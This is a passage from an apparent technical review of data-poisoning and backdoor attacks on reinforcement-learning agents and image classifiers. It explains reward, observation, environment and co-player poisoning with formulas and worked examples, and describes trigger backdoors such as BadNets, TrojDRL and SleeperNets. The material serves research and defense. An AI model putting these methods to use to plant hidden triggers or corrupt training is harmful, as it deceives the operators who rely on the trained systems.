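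In their earlier white-box study of recovery, attacks on 20% or 40% of observations lowered noisy agents' scores further than those of ordinary agents, although the noisy agents began to recover sooner. When the attacker altered every observation at test time, the noisy agents did worse in every comparison. Noise in the weights may therefore help mainly against attackers who depend on a surrogate. These studies did not test it against a white-box attack with a target policy during training.

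### Inducing a chosen action

In *Execute Order 66*, Foley, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) ran the kind of test that the Pong experiment had lacked. They chose one screen that the agent would not see in training and one action they wanted it to take there. After training, they showed the agent the unaltered screen and recorded the probability of each action.

The attack adapts gradient matching, which Geiping and colleagues used against image classifiers. It slightly alters the screens the agent trains on, so that training makes the agent more likely to take an action the attacker chose when it sees a screen the attacker chose. The attacker does not change the agent's actions or rewards. The agents learned with PPO, which discards old experience as the policy changes, so the attacker had to keep computing new poison from the victim's current weights.

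In Breakout, tiny changes could induce any of the four actions without lowering the agent's score. Seaquest was harder because unpoisoned agents had a strong preference on the chosen screen, where they fired while moving up and to the right 72% of the time. The table shows the Seaquest results when Foley and colleagues altered 25% of the training observations. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and each figure for poisoned agents is an average over ten of them.

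| Action the attacker wanted | Probability without poison | Pixels changed by at most 1 | Pixels changed by at most 8 | Game score with the larger changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.1% | 77% | 93% | 948 |
| Down | 0.05% | 30% | 66% | 858 |
| Up and right | 6% | 76% | 88% | 2,139 |

Unpoisoned agents scored 1,696 on average. The attack therefore lowered the score when the chosen action was very different from the agent's usual one, and an operator who tracked the score might notice the drop.

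This is good evidence that altered observations alone can teach an agent a chosen response that persists on an unaltered screen. However, it covers only one response, not a whole policy, and the attack was white-box. When Foley and colleagues designed the poison on a separate agent, it failed to induce any of the four actions in Breakout, even though they had altered all of the training data. They suspect this was because the two agents had started from different weights and were at different stages of learning. The failure is consistent with the 70% transfer rate in Pong because that test was easier. A perturbation there only had to change how a second network reacted to the altered screen, whereas the poison had to push the victim's weights in a particular direction.

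Lu and colleagues found a way to influence a learning agent without access to its weights and with far less control over what it sees. Their attacker can only append a few numbers to the agent's observation and cannot alter the rest. These numbers depend on the current state but have no effect on the game, like a rented billboard beside a road where a car is learning to drive.

They proved that the choice of message cannot affect an agent that keeps a separate table entry for every combination of state and message, provided that the entries for a state start out equal. Each state always comes with the same message, so the agent updates one entry per state in the same way whatever the message is. A neural network shares its weights between states, so a well-chosen message can make learning about one state spoil what the network has learned about another. In four simple simulated tasks, agents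 that received such messages learned much worse than those that received random messages or zeros.

The attacker can also use the messages to take control after training. In one task, a simulated robot arm learned to reach for a blue circle while receiving the attacker's messages. New messages at test time then directed it to a different point, almost as accurately as if it had trained for that goal. The attacker had never seen this particular agent's weights or actions, but it had to simulate the whole training process many times, which for the simplest task meant training more than eight million agents. It could also control the arm only while the messages kept arriving.

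## Teaching an agent a chosen policy through altered rewards and environments

Altering an agent's rewards changes its learning target directly, whereas altering its observations only indirectly affects the values it learns. An attacker who alters rewards can often calculate in advance which policy the agent will learn. This calculation is simplest when the agent learns from stored data, because the attacker can see all of the data before learning begins.

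### Rewriting the rewards in stored data

In offline, or batch, reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of records $(s, a, r, s')$ instead of from its own actions. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) showed that an attacker can teach such an agent a chosen policy by changing only the rewards. The attack is white-box, meaning the attacker has the whole data set and knows how the agent learns from it.

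The agent first builds a model of its environment. For each combination of state and action, it averages the recorded rewards and counts how often each next state followed. It then computes the best policy for that model. Let $r^0$ be the recorded rewards, $r$ the altered ones and $\pi^\dagger$ the target policy. The attacker solves

$$\begin{aligned}
\min_{r,\,Q}\;\; & \lVert r - r^0\rVert_p \\
\text{subject to}\;\; & \hat R(s,a) = \text{the average of } r \text{ over the records of } (s,a) \\
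& Q(s,a) = \hat R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\, Q\big(s', \pi^\dagger(s')\big) \\
& Q\big(s,\pi^\dagger(s)\big) \ge Q(s,a) + \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } a \ne \pi^\dagger(s)
\end{aligned}$$

The objective in the top line is the square root of the sum of squared changes when $p = 2$, and the sum of absolute changes when $p = 1$. The last condition requires the target action to be the best in every state by a margin $\varepsilon$.

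In most poisoning attacks, the hard part is predicting the result of training. This is easier here because changing the rewards does not affect the estimated transition probabilities $\hat P$, so the attacker can treat them as constants. The usual equation for $Q$ contains a maximum over the next action, which would make the problem non-linear. The attacker can replace this maximum with the target action's value, because the last condition guarantees that this value is the highest. All the conditions are then linear and the objective is convex, so the attacker can find a global optimum, not just a local one as in the attack on support vector machines.

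A solution also always exists. For example, the attacker can set the reward of every target action to $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$ and every other reward to $-\gamma\varepsilon$, which gives the target actions a value of $\varepsilon$ and all other actions a value of 0.

### An example with two actions

Suppose there is one state and two actions, A and B, with ten records of each. The mean reward is 1.0 for A and 0.6 for B. Both actions lead back to the same state, so future rewards cancel out of the comparison and the agent chooses A. The attacker wants B to be better by 0.1, so they have to change the difference between the means by 0.5.

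The attacker can do this with the smallest sum of squared changes by lowering every reward for A by 0.25 and raising every reward for B by 0.25. The new means are 0.75 for A and 0.85 for B. The squared changes add up to $20 \times 0.25^2 = 1.25$, and the square root of this sum is about 1.12. Changing only one action's rewards by 0.5 would double the sum of squares to 2.5.

If the data contained 100 records of A and still ten of B, the attacker would lower A's rewards by 0.045 and raise B's by 0.455. The average reward of a rarely recorded action is easier to shift because it depends on few records.

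If the attacker instead minimizes the sum of absolute changes, the total in the original example is 5 however they divide the changes. They could raise a single reward for B by 5 and leave the other 19 records alone. Ma and colleagues note that choosing $p = 1$ produces sparse attacks like this, which may be easier to carry out and harder to detect.

The attacker can also estimate the cost before solving the problem. Let $G$ be the largest amount, over all states, by which the target action's value on the clean data falls short of the best alternative, plus the margin $\varepsilon$. With $T$ records in total and at least $n_{\min}$ for each combination of state and action, Ma and colleagues proved that

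$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\gamma)\, G\, n_{\min}^{1/p} \;\le\; \lVert r - r^0\rVert_p \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}(1+\gamma)\, G\, T^{1/p}$$

In the example, $G$ is 0.5. With a discount of 0.9 and $p = 2$, the bounds are 0.08 and 2.12, compared with the true cost of 1.12.

Their experiments used small simulated tasks. The table gives the size of the changes and of the original rewards, both as the square root of a sum of squares.

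| Task | What the attacker wanted | Changes | Original rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two states | Switch state at every step instead of staying | 2 | 1.41 |
| Grid with one goal | Take a different route | 2.64 | 21.61 |
| Grid with two goals | Go to the farther goal | 0.38 | 11.09 |
| Simulated vehicle | Stop near a different point | 0.73 | 112.94 |

The attack succeeded in all four. In the one-goal grid, the largest reward changes along the two routes were near the start, because those rewards contribute most to the values the agent uses to choose a route.

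The vehicle used a different learner, a linear controller that estimates the equations of motion and the cost of each action. Such a controller cannot learn every policy, so the attacker wrote their own cost function and used the best policy for it as the target. The exact attack problem was also harder to solve, so Ma and colleagues solved a stricter convex version, which may change the data more than necessary. The controller learned the target policy to the precision they report.

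The size of a change alone is a poor guide to its effect. In the two-state task, Ma and colleagues also tried reward shaping, an established technique that alters rewards to speed up learning. It lowered all four rewards by 1, a change as large as the attack's, but the agent still learned to stay where it was because the preferred action kept its advantage.

### How much false reward an online learner can tolerate

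An agent that learns online collects its own data, so the attacker has to alter each reward as it arrives. In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) studied such attacks on Q-learning with a table of values. Their attacker knows the environment, watches the agent's table at every step and can change each reward by at most $\Delta$. They use "policy manipulation" for the goal of forcing a target policy on the agent for as many steps as possible.

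If every reward changes by at most $\Delta$, a discounted sum of rewards changes by at most $\Delta(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = \Delta/(1-\gamma)$. Zhang and colleagues proved that the learned values eventually stay within this distance of the true ones, $Q^*$, whatever the attacker does, provided that the learning rate shrinks in the usual way. For a worse action to overtake the best one, the two values together have to move by more than the gap between them. The agent therefore ends up with the correct policy $\pi^*$ whenever $\Delta$ is below

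$$\Delta_1 = \frac{1-\gamma}{2}\, \min_s \Big[ Q^*\big(s,\pi^*(s)\big) - \max_{a \ne \pi^*(s)} Q^*(s,a) \Big]$$

Another limit, $\Delta_2$, uses the largest gap between the best action and the attacker's preferred action instead of the smallest gap between any two. Below $\Delta_2$ the attacker cannot make the agent keep to the target policy, though they may still stop it from settling on the correct one. If the target policy prescribes one action in each state the attacker cares about, the attack is certain to be possible when $\Delta$ exceeds

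$$\Delta_3 = \frac{1+\gamma}{2}\, \max_s \Big[ \max_{a \ne \pi^\dagger(s)} Q^*(s,a) - Q^*\big(s,\pi^\dagger(s)\big) \Big]_+$$

where the maximum runs over those states and $[x]_+$ is $x$ if positive and 0 otherwise.

For two actions A and B, worth 1.0 and 0.6, with a discount of 0.9, the agent is safe if each reward can change by less than 0.02 and open to attack if each can change by more than 0.38. Lowering every reward for A and raising every reward for B by slightly more than 0.2 is enough to reverse their order. The limits can therefore leave a wide range in which they do not show whether an attack will work.

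The guarantee for $\Delta_3$ uses a fixed attack, in which the false reward depends only on the state and the action. This attack can be very slow because the agent must reach every state through occasional random moves. If the states form a chain and the agent currently prefers to go right, it reaches the left end only after a run of random moves to the left. The expected time to get there can grow exponentially with the number of states.

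An adaptive attack also uses the agent's current table to calculate, at each step, the reward that will immediately make the wanted action the best one in the current state. Zhang and colleagues' version uses such rewards to lead the agent to one target state after another, beginning with the one farthest from the starting state, so that travelling to a nearer state does not undo what the agent has learned at a farther one. If the number of target states is at most proportional to the logarithm of the total number of states, the time needed in a grid world grows only polynomially.

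The drawback is that individual rewards have to be changed more. Suppose the agent values A at 1.0 and B at 0.6, and moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new reward. If we ignore future rewards, raising B's value above 1.0 in one update requires the attacker to add more than 4 to a single reward for B.

In a five-state chain, the agent loses 0.1 with each move and earns 1 at the right-hand end. The attacker wanted it to move left in the leftmost state, into the wall. Zhang and colleagues calculated that the agent was safe if rewards changed by less than 0.0069, and that a fixed attack was certain to work if the attacker could change them by more than 0.132. With changes of up to 0.2, the agent under the fixed attack did not follow the attacker's chosen policy for an average of 9,430 of 100,000 steps. The adaptive attack reduced this to 30.4 steps, but it was allowed changes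 of up to 1, so part of the difference may come from the larger limit.

### Changing the rewards or the world

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, removed the attacker's need to know the learning algorithm, though the attacker still knows the environment's true rewards and transition probabilities. The agent maximises its undiscounted average reward per step. The attacker assumes only that the agent's regret, the shortfall from what the best policy would have earned, grows more slowly than time, which means the agent makes mistakes less and less often.

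To make the target policy optimal, the attacker seems to have to compare it with every other policy. Rakhsha and colleagues proved that it is enough to compare it with its neighbours, the policies that differ from it in one state. With 100 states and two actions, this leaves 100 comparisons instead of about $10^{30}$. For the neighbour that takes action $a$ in state $s$, define

$$\chi(s,a) = \left[\frac{\rho' - \rho^\dagger + \varepsilon}{\mu'(s)}\right]_+$$

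where $\rho^\dagger$ and $\rho'$ are the average rewards of the target policy and the neighbour, and $\mu'(s)$ is the share of its time that the neighbour spends in $s$. If the neighbour rarely visits $s$, the attacker has to change the reward there by more to affect the average. The attack on rewards is always possible, and the cheapest change from the true rewards $R$ to false rewards $\hat R$ satisfies

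$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\, \max_{s,a} \chi(s,a) \;\le\; \lVert \hat R - R\rVert_p \;\le\; \lVert \chi\rVert_p$$

The number $\kappa$ measures how much the possible next states overlap across state-action pairs. It is 1 if every pair leads to the same next states with the same probabilities, and 0 if at least two pairs have no next state in common, in which case the lower bound is vacuous.

In the two-action example, $\kappa$ is 1 and $\chi$ is 0.5 for action A. If an attack is measured by its largest single change to a reward, the lower bound is 0.25 and the upper bound is 0.5. The attacker reaches the lower bound by changing both actions' rewards by 0.25, and the upper bound by lowering A's rewards by 0.5 and leaving B's alone.

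Against an online learner, the attack with the larger change is the cheaper one. Once the agent has learned to choose B, an attacker who falsifies B's rewards has to keep doing so at every step. Over 10,000 steps, changing both actions costs $10{,}000 \times 0.25 = 2{,}500$. If the agent tries A only 500 times, lowering A's rewards costs just 250. Rakhsha and colleagues therefore leave the rewards of target actions unchanged and lower every other reward by $\chi(s,a)$. The expected number of steps on which the agent departs from the target policy over $T$ steps is then at most

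$$\frac{\mu_{\max}}{\varepsilon}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Regret}(T)\big] + 2\lVert V\rVert_\infty\Big)$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the largest of the shares $\mu'(s)$, and $V$ is the value of each state relative to the average. Multiplying the expression above by the largest $\chi$ gives a bound on the total cost. Both grow more slowly than $T$, so an agent that learns efficiently can also be misled at low cost.

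The attacker can instead change which state follows an action. In stock management, for example, someone who controls demand can affect how much stock remains, even if they cannot change how the manager calculates profit. Rakhsha and colleagues' attack raises the chance that unwanted actions lead to the state that is worst under the target policy, and leaves the effects of the target actions unchanged.

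This does not always work. In the two-action example, there is no other state to send the agent to, and if every state and action pays the same, no change of destination makes a difference. Rakhsha and colleagues give a sufficient condition. For every action that the attack must make less attractive,

$$\beta(s,a) = R\big(s,\pi^\dagger(s)\big) - R(s,a) + B(s) - V_{\min} - \delta\,(V_{\max} - V_{\min}) \;\ge\; \varepsilon\,(1 + D)$$

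$B(s)$ is the expected value of the next state after the target action, and $D$ is the longest expected travel time between two states under the target policy. The attacker must keep at least a fraction $\delta$ of every original transition probability. The condition holds if the target action gives a sufficiently higher immediate reward than the other actions, or if $B(s)$ is sufficiently higher than the value of the worst state.

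When it holds, the cost of changing the transitions from $P$ to $\hat P$ is bounded above by

$$\lVert \hat P - P\rVert_p \le 2\lVert \Lambda\rVert_p, \qquad \Lambda(s,a) = \frac{\chi_0(s,a) + \varepsilon(1+D)}{\chi_0(s,a) + \beta(s,a)}$$

where $\chi_0$ is $\chi$ without the margin, and $\Lambda$ is 0 for actions that are already unattractive enough. Any successful attack costs at least $\delta\kappa \max \chi_0 / (2\lVert V\rVert_\infty)$.

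In simulations with four states, the reward attack worked at every margin, but the transition attack was impossible at margins above 0.85. Rakhsha and colleagues also tested both attacks against UCRL, a standard algorithm with low regret. When the attacks did not alter the outcomes of target actions, the agent came to follow the target policy and the attacker's average change per step fell towards zero. When the attacks also altered those outcomes, the total change kept growing in proportion to time.

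### Attackers who have to learn the environment

In *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021) designed an attack called U2 for attackers with limited knowledge, such as a seller who posts fake purchases to influence a shop's ranking system without knowing the market or the ranking algorithm in detail. The attack requires a series of agents that learn the same task one after another, such as driving systems or personal assistants.

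The attacker uses the first few agents to explore the environment. It replaces every reward with a coin flip, 0 or 1, so that all actions have the same average reward. An agent that is good at finding small differences between actions must then try each action many times to rule them out. Meanwhile, the attacker records the true rewards and transitions.

The attacker uses these records to narrow down what the environment can be, then chooses false rewards that would work in every environment still consistent with the data. Suppose the attacker knows the two mean rewards, 1.0 and 0.6, only to within 0.05. In the worst case the true values are 1.05 and 0.55, so the attacker has to lower A's rewards by 0.6 instead of 0.5.

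As the number of agents grows, the cost of exploration per agent falls towards zero, leaving a cost close to that of the white-box attack. The attacker can narrow the gap by exploring for longer. The paper's main text gives a proof of this but no experiments. The proof assumes that there are finitely many states, that agents visit all of them under any policy, and that agents reliably find nearly optimal policies. An operator might also notice that the first agents' rewards were random.

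An attacker can also learn to falsify the environment's response during the attack. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* lists work by Liu and Lai (2021) in which an attacker who does not know the environment replaces the agent's action before it takes effect. The agent then learns false consequences for its actions, as it would if it were driving a car with tampered actuators.

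These methods require a computation for each state, which is impossible when the states are camera images or joint angles. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022) describes attacks on agents that use neural networks. The attacker knows in advance only which states and actions are possible. At each step it sees the current state, action and reward, but it does not know the learning algorithm or the environment's rules, and it does not learn from past steps.

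Two attacks use a policy drawn at random before training. "Action evasion" penalises the agent whenever it does what the random policy would do. In a maze, this discourages one direction at every location, and at some junction that direction is likely to be the only way out. In an open field, the agent can take another route, so "action inducing" penalises every action except the one the random policy would take. The agent should then learn to wander.

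Xu and colleagues tested the attacks on eight simulated control tasks with six learning algorithms, limiting them to between 0.5% and 20% of training time steps. Both attacks usually made the agent's best policy much worse, while changing rewards at random times had little effect in most cases. Neither attack was always better than the other, and they failed in some cases, including when one algorithm was learning to land a spacecraft. Each change exceeded the range of average reward per step, because smaller changes might have had no effect.

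These attacks aimed only to make the agent perform badly, and Xu and colleagues list the inability to induce a chosen policy as a limitation. Xu and Singh then presented what they call the first black-box attack that can induce one, in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023). With limited changes to the rewards, an attacker who knew neither the algorithm nor the environment could make several modern algorithms learn various target policies.

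*Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that random changes were the only earlier general attack on deep agents that learn from stored data. Wu and colleagues describe a white-box attack on teams of agents, related to Ma and colleagues' method. It alters the stored rewards so that each agent does best by following its target policy whatever the others do, which means the attacker doesn't have to attack them one by one.

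The label "black-box" is again unreliable. Rakhsha and colleagues apply it to an attack on deep agents by Sun and colleagues, but Xu and colleagues object that this attack requires knowing the agent's update rule and uses more computation than the agent does. *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026), an applied study of controllers for surfaces that redirect radio signals, still assumes an attacker who knows both the environment and the learning algorithm. Whenever the agent is doing well, the attacker shrinks the agent's reward or reverses its sign.

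### Poisoning through a co-player

Some agents calculate their rewards internally, where an attacker cannot change them. Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, considered an attacker who controls only another player in the environment. The attacker wants the victim to adopt a target policy as its best response to that player. The victim is still learning, unlike KataGo, which was fixed when adversarial policies beat it.

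Suppose the co-player chooses between $a$ and $b$, and the victim chooses $a$, $b$ or "pass". The victim earns 1 for matching the co-player, 0.7 for passing and 0 otherwise. Without an attack, the co-player always plays $a$, so the victim learns to play $a$. To make passing better than either alternative by at least 0.1, the attacker can have the co-player play $b$ 40% of the time. Playing $a$ is then worth 0.6 and playing $b$ 0.4, so the victim learns to pass.

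The attack becomes impossible if the reward for passing is less than 0.6. No matter how the co-player mixes its moves, either $a$ or $b$ matches at least half the time and earns at least 0.5 on average. An attacker who could alter the rewards would only need to raise the reward for passing to 1.1.

Mohammadi and colleagues proved that even deciding whether such an attack exists is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method for all cases is known. The co-player's behaviour affects both the victim's rewards and the states the two agents reach, and the interaction between these effects makes the conditions non-linear. The problem becomes easy if the co-player cannot influence which states follow and the victim visits every state.

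They measure the cost by how far the co-player's action probabilities depart from its normal behaviour, which keeps the attack inconspicuous. Any successful attack costs at least

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{2} \cdot \frac{\max \chi_0}{\lVert R\rVert_\infty + \gamma \lVert V\rVert_\infty}$$

with $\chi_0$ and $V$ redefined for two players and discounted rewards. In the example, which lasts one round, this gives 0.15, while the attacker actually pays 0.8.

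For small environments, Mohammadi and colleagues use a search method that changes the co-player's policy a little at a time. It holds state frequencies fixed during each step, which makes the step a convex problem, and then recalculates them. In a navigation task and a stock-management task, it found attacks with much lower cost than simple fixed strategies did. The attacks became harder or impossible when the victim was a less exact learner, because the attacker then had to make passable alternatives to the target policy clearly worse. For larger environments, the researchers alternated between training a neural network for the co-player and one for a simulated victim. In two goal-reaching games, the resulting attacks brought newly trained victims closer to the target policy than simple strategies did, if the attacker gave enough weight to success over cost.

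### Environments and learners that resist

Zhang and colleagues' limits suggest defending an agent by designing rewards so that the best action leads by a wide margin. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that some environments are hard to poison for a different reason. They studied linear environments, in which each state-action pair has a list of features $\phi(s,a)$ and the reward is a weighted sum of them, $\phi(s,a) \cdot \theta$. The features also determine the transition probabilities.

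Suppose actions A and B have a single feature, equal to 1.0 for A and 0.6 for B, with a weight of 1, so their true rewards are again 1.0 and 0.6. An agent that learns the weight, instead of a separate value for each action, uses B's rewards to predict A's. The attacker can falsify A's rewards, but as the agent turns to B and receives true rewards of 0.6, it infers again that the weight is about 1 and that A's reward should be about 1.0. It then returns to A, and the attacker has to keep falsifying A's rewards. Falsifying B's rewards as well would also require changes at every step.

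The general test finds the largest margin $\varepsilon^\star$ by which some choice of weights can put the target policy ahead without changing the rewards of target actions. In the example, $\varepsilon^\star$ is −0.4. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues proved that an attack whose total cost grows more slowly than time exists exactly when $\varepsilon^\star$ is positive. The test reproduces Zhang and colleagues' threshold $\Delta_3$ when each state-action pair has its own feature and the limit applies to each change instead of to the weights.

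To try the test on three standard control tasks, they first trained a network to find features that make each task approximately linear. Different training runs gave different features, so the same task could be vulnerable in one run and robust in another. They collected 100 vulnerable and 100 robust versions of each task.

| Task | Vulnerable by the test: attacker reached the goal | Robust by the test: attack failed |
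|---|---|---|
| Running robot | 100% | 91% |
| Car on a hill | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 93% |

The test therefore predicts well, but an attack still succeeded in about one in ten of the cases it classed as robust. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues warn that the guarantee covers the linear version and may not hold for the original task. They also designed a black-box attack whose total tampering over $T$ episodes grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$, under further assumptions about the data and the learner. If that attack's own test fails, a different attack may still succeed.

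The other defense is to change the learner. Corruption-robust algorithms are guaranteed to learn well even when an attacker has altered a limited amount of their data. Ordinary efficient learners lack this protection because they soon stop trying actions that look bad, so an attacker needs to falsify only a few rewards.

In the two-action example, taking the median of the ten rewards for each action, instead of the mean, would make the learner largely robust to the attack that raised one reward by 5. It would not help against the attack that shifted all 20 rewards by 0.25, because that attack moves the medians as much as the means.

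According to Xu and colleagues, researchers have proved such guarantees for problems with a finite number of states and actions, but the results do not carry over to deep reinforcement learning. One algorithm from 2021 has a guarantee for a simplified version of the deep setting, in which the set of actions is finite and values are linear in known features. Its designers also tested it on deep agents, using an attack that reverses the sign of the rewards. Xu and colleagues found that attack much weaker than their own, so the algorithm's success against it may give a false sense of security.

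## Hidden triggers in image classifiers and in trained agents

A backdoor affects a model's behavior only when its trigger is present, whereas poisoned rewards change an agent's behavior all the time, so the agent's owner may notice. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed how to plant a backdoor in an image classifier.

### How a network learns a trigger

Gu and colleagues considered a customer who pays an outside company to train a network. The customer specifies the architecture, supplies the training data and receives the weights, then checks the network's accuracy on images the company has never seen. A dishonest company could add a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the first network's output, but the customer would notice the change in architecture. The company therefore has to build the trigger detector into the weights of the original network.

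The company can put it there by poisoning. It copies some of the training images, stamps a small mark on each copy, changes the copy's label and trains on everything together. Suppose the network's preference for "stop sign" over "speed limit" is

$$s(x) = g(x) + v\, m(x)$$

where $g(x)$ is the evidence from the sign itself, $m(x)$ is 1 if the mark is present and 0 if not, and $v$ is a weight. For a clean stop sign, let $g$ be 4. The marked copy has the same $g$ but the label "speed limit", so training can fit both images only by pushing $v$ below −4. On a clean image $m$ is 0, so $v$ has no effect there, and the customer's accuracy check cannot reveal it.

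A real network also has to learn to compute $m$. In a classifier of handwritten digits, some filters in the first layer seemed only to detect the mark. The mark could be a single bright pixel in a corner that is dark in every genuine image. Gu and colleagues ran this attack for all 90 ordered pairs of digits. The network gave the attacker's label to at least 99.9% of marked digits, while its error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

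They then trained a detector of US traffic signs to classify stop signs as speed-limit signs when the stop signs carried a mark about the size of a Post-it note.

| Mark | Accuracy on all clean signs | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | Marked stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest training) | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
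| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell in all three cases, by 12 points with the bomb. A customer who checked each class separately might have become suspicious. In another version, the yellow square could trigger any wrong label, and the network classified only 1.3% of marked signs correctly, compared with 82% for an honestly trained network.

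The researchers also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence, though the test used only one sign.

The backdoor partly survived retraining. When a user adapted the US network to Swedish signs by keeping the early layers and retraining the later ones on clean images, its accuracy was 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on marked ones. An attacker who first amplified the neurons that respond to the mark could lower accuracy on marked signs to 45.1%, but this also reduced accuracy on clean signs to 68.3%.

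This attacker controls all of training. In some of the digit experiments, Gu and colleagues had to adjust the step size and the number of images per step to get the network to fit the poisoned data. An attacker who only supplies data could not make those adjustments. Also in 2017, Chen and colleagues considered this weaker attacker, who adds examples to the training data and leaves the training to the victim.

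### An agent that copies demonstrations

Some agents learn by imitating recorded demonstrations, a method called behavioural cloning. This is supervised learning, with the observation as the input and the demonstrator's action as the label, so a backdoor works much as it does in a classifier. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (Kalra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can edit the recordings but not the training process.

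One clean-label attack poisoned recordings of a simulated racing car. The attackers put a red patch of 3 by 3 pixels on some frames in which the demonstrator accelerated, and left the recorded actions unchanged. The patch predicts acceleration perfectly, so the network learns to rely on it. They marked 5% of the acceleration frames, or 2.31% of all frames. The trained policy accelerated on 96% of marked observations, compared with 31% for a policy trained without poisoning. When the patch was absent, it drove as well as the unpoisoned policy.

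Accelerating on a straight road does little harm, so the attacker's timing matters. Kalra and colleagues allowed 100 marked frames per run. Marking random frames lowered the average score only from 833 to 795. Marking frames where the policy was almost certain about some other action lowered it to −4,732, although the results varied widely. To find those frames, the attacker has to see the policy's action probabilities as it drives.

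### Marking what a reinforcement learner sees

Reinforcement learning has no labels to change, so the attacker has to make the target action rewarding. Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) did this in *TrojDRL* with agents learning six Atari games. Their attacker sits between the agent and the game, adds a small grey patch to a few screens and changes the reward that follows.

In the targeted version, the agent receives +1 on a marked screen if it takes the attacker's target action and −1 otherwise. The penalty is necessary because the learning algorithm compares each action with the average for that screen, so no action would stand out if they all earned +1. A "weak" attacker waits for the agent to choose the target action by itself. A "strong" attacker also controls the actions, forcing the target action on half of the marked screens and a different one on the rest. In the untargeted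 version, the attacker replaces the agent's action with a random one on every marked screen and always rewards it, so the agent learns to act randomly when it sees the patch.

The targeted attacks needed only 20,000 marked screens out of 80 million, or 0.025% of time steps. The untargeted attack needed more. Kiourti and colleagues measured the harm by counting how many steps a trained agent played in Breakout before losing a life.

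| Attack during training | Steps survived with the patch showing | Steps survived without it |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted, strong | 24 | 660 |
| Targeted, weak | 26 | 621 |
| Untargeted | 20 | 741 |
| None | 723 | 613 |

The differences in the last column are small compared with the variation between games, so by this measure the untargeted attack did as much harm as the others. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) repeated the attacks in *BehaviorGuard* and found larger differences between them in whole-game scores. In Seaquest, the patch cut the average score from 1,663 to 141 after the strong targeted attack and to 125 after the weak one, but only to 717 after the untargeted attack. In both sets of results, the attacker gained little or nothing from controlling the agent's actions.

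### Why a fixed reward can fail

A bonus of +1 works only if the agent doesn't have to give up a larger future reward to get it. Suppose an agent can either stop, which ends the episode with no reward, or continue to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every later step. With a discount factor of 0.99, continuing is worth 99. If an attacker who wants the agent to stop when it sees a mark adds a bonus of 1 for stopping and a penalty of 1 for continuing, stopping is worth 1 and continuing is worth 98. An equal bonus and penalty would each have to exceed 49.5 to make the agent prefer stopping.

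Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) proved in *SleeperNets* that in some environments no fixed bonus is large enough for the attack to work. Suppose an agent at a marked step can either take the target action or continue to a long series of steps that normally give no reward, and the attacker marks 1% of those steps too. The agent can collect the bonus $c$ at each of these later marked steps by taking the target action. With a discount of 0.999, the later bonuses are together worth about $10c$, so an agent that continues loses $c$ once and gains about ten times as much afterwards. Raising $c$ doesn't help, because both amounts grow in proportion. The bonuses can also spoil the agent's ordinary behaviour, because a longer route to the same goal passes more marked steps.

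Their own attack, SleeperNets, calculates a different reward for each marked step. If $a^\dagger$ is the target action and $V(s')$ is the value of the next state, the false reward is

$$r' = \mathbb{1}[a = a^\dagger] - \gamma V(s')$$

where the first term is 1 for the target action and 0 for any other. The agent judges an action by its reward plus $\gamma V(s')$, so the future cancels out, and the action is worth 1 if it is the target and 0 if not. In the first example, going on now earns −99 at once and 99 later, a total of 0, while stopping is worth 1. The attacker also corrects the reward on the step before each marked one, so that the values of unmarked states stay as they were.

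Rathbun and colleagues proved that, under this attack, a policy is optimal on marked observations exactly when it always takes the target action, and on unmarked observations exactly when it would be optimal without the attack. The proof assumes that the mark never occurs naturally, that no two observations look the same once marked, and that the attacker knows the value of every state under the agent's current policy. The attack also succeeds only to the extent that the learner finds an optimal policy.

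In practice, the attacker waits for an episode to finish, estimates the values from the rewards the agent later received, and edits the record before the agent trains on it. This requires access to the computer that trains the agent. In six simulated tasks, with at most 0.5% of observations marked, the trained agents took the target action essentially every time they saw the mark and kept at least 96.5% of their normal return. In the hardest task, a car merging on a highway, the weak TrojDRL attack succeeded 57% of the time.

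### Rewriting the action instead of the reward

A reward of −99 stands out in an environment where rewards lie between 0 and 1. Many training programs also clip rewards to a fixed range, which would turn the −99 into 0 and make continuing the better choice again. In *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024) therefore looked for an attack that keeps every reward within its natural range.

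Forcing the agent to take the target action does not help, because the agent then experiences the action's real consequences. The proposed solution is to falsify the record of what the agent did. Suppose the agent went on and reached a good state. The attacker adds the mark to the stored observation, changes the stored action from "go on" to "stop", and sets the reward to 1, the maximum. The record now shows that stopping led to the good state, so stopping appears to be worth $1 + 99 = 100$, while going on is worth 99.

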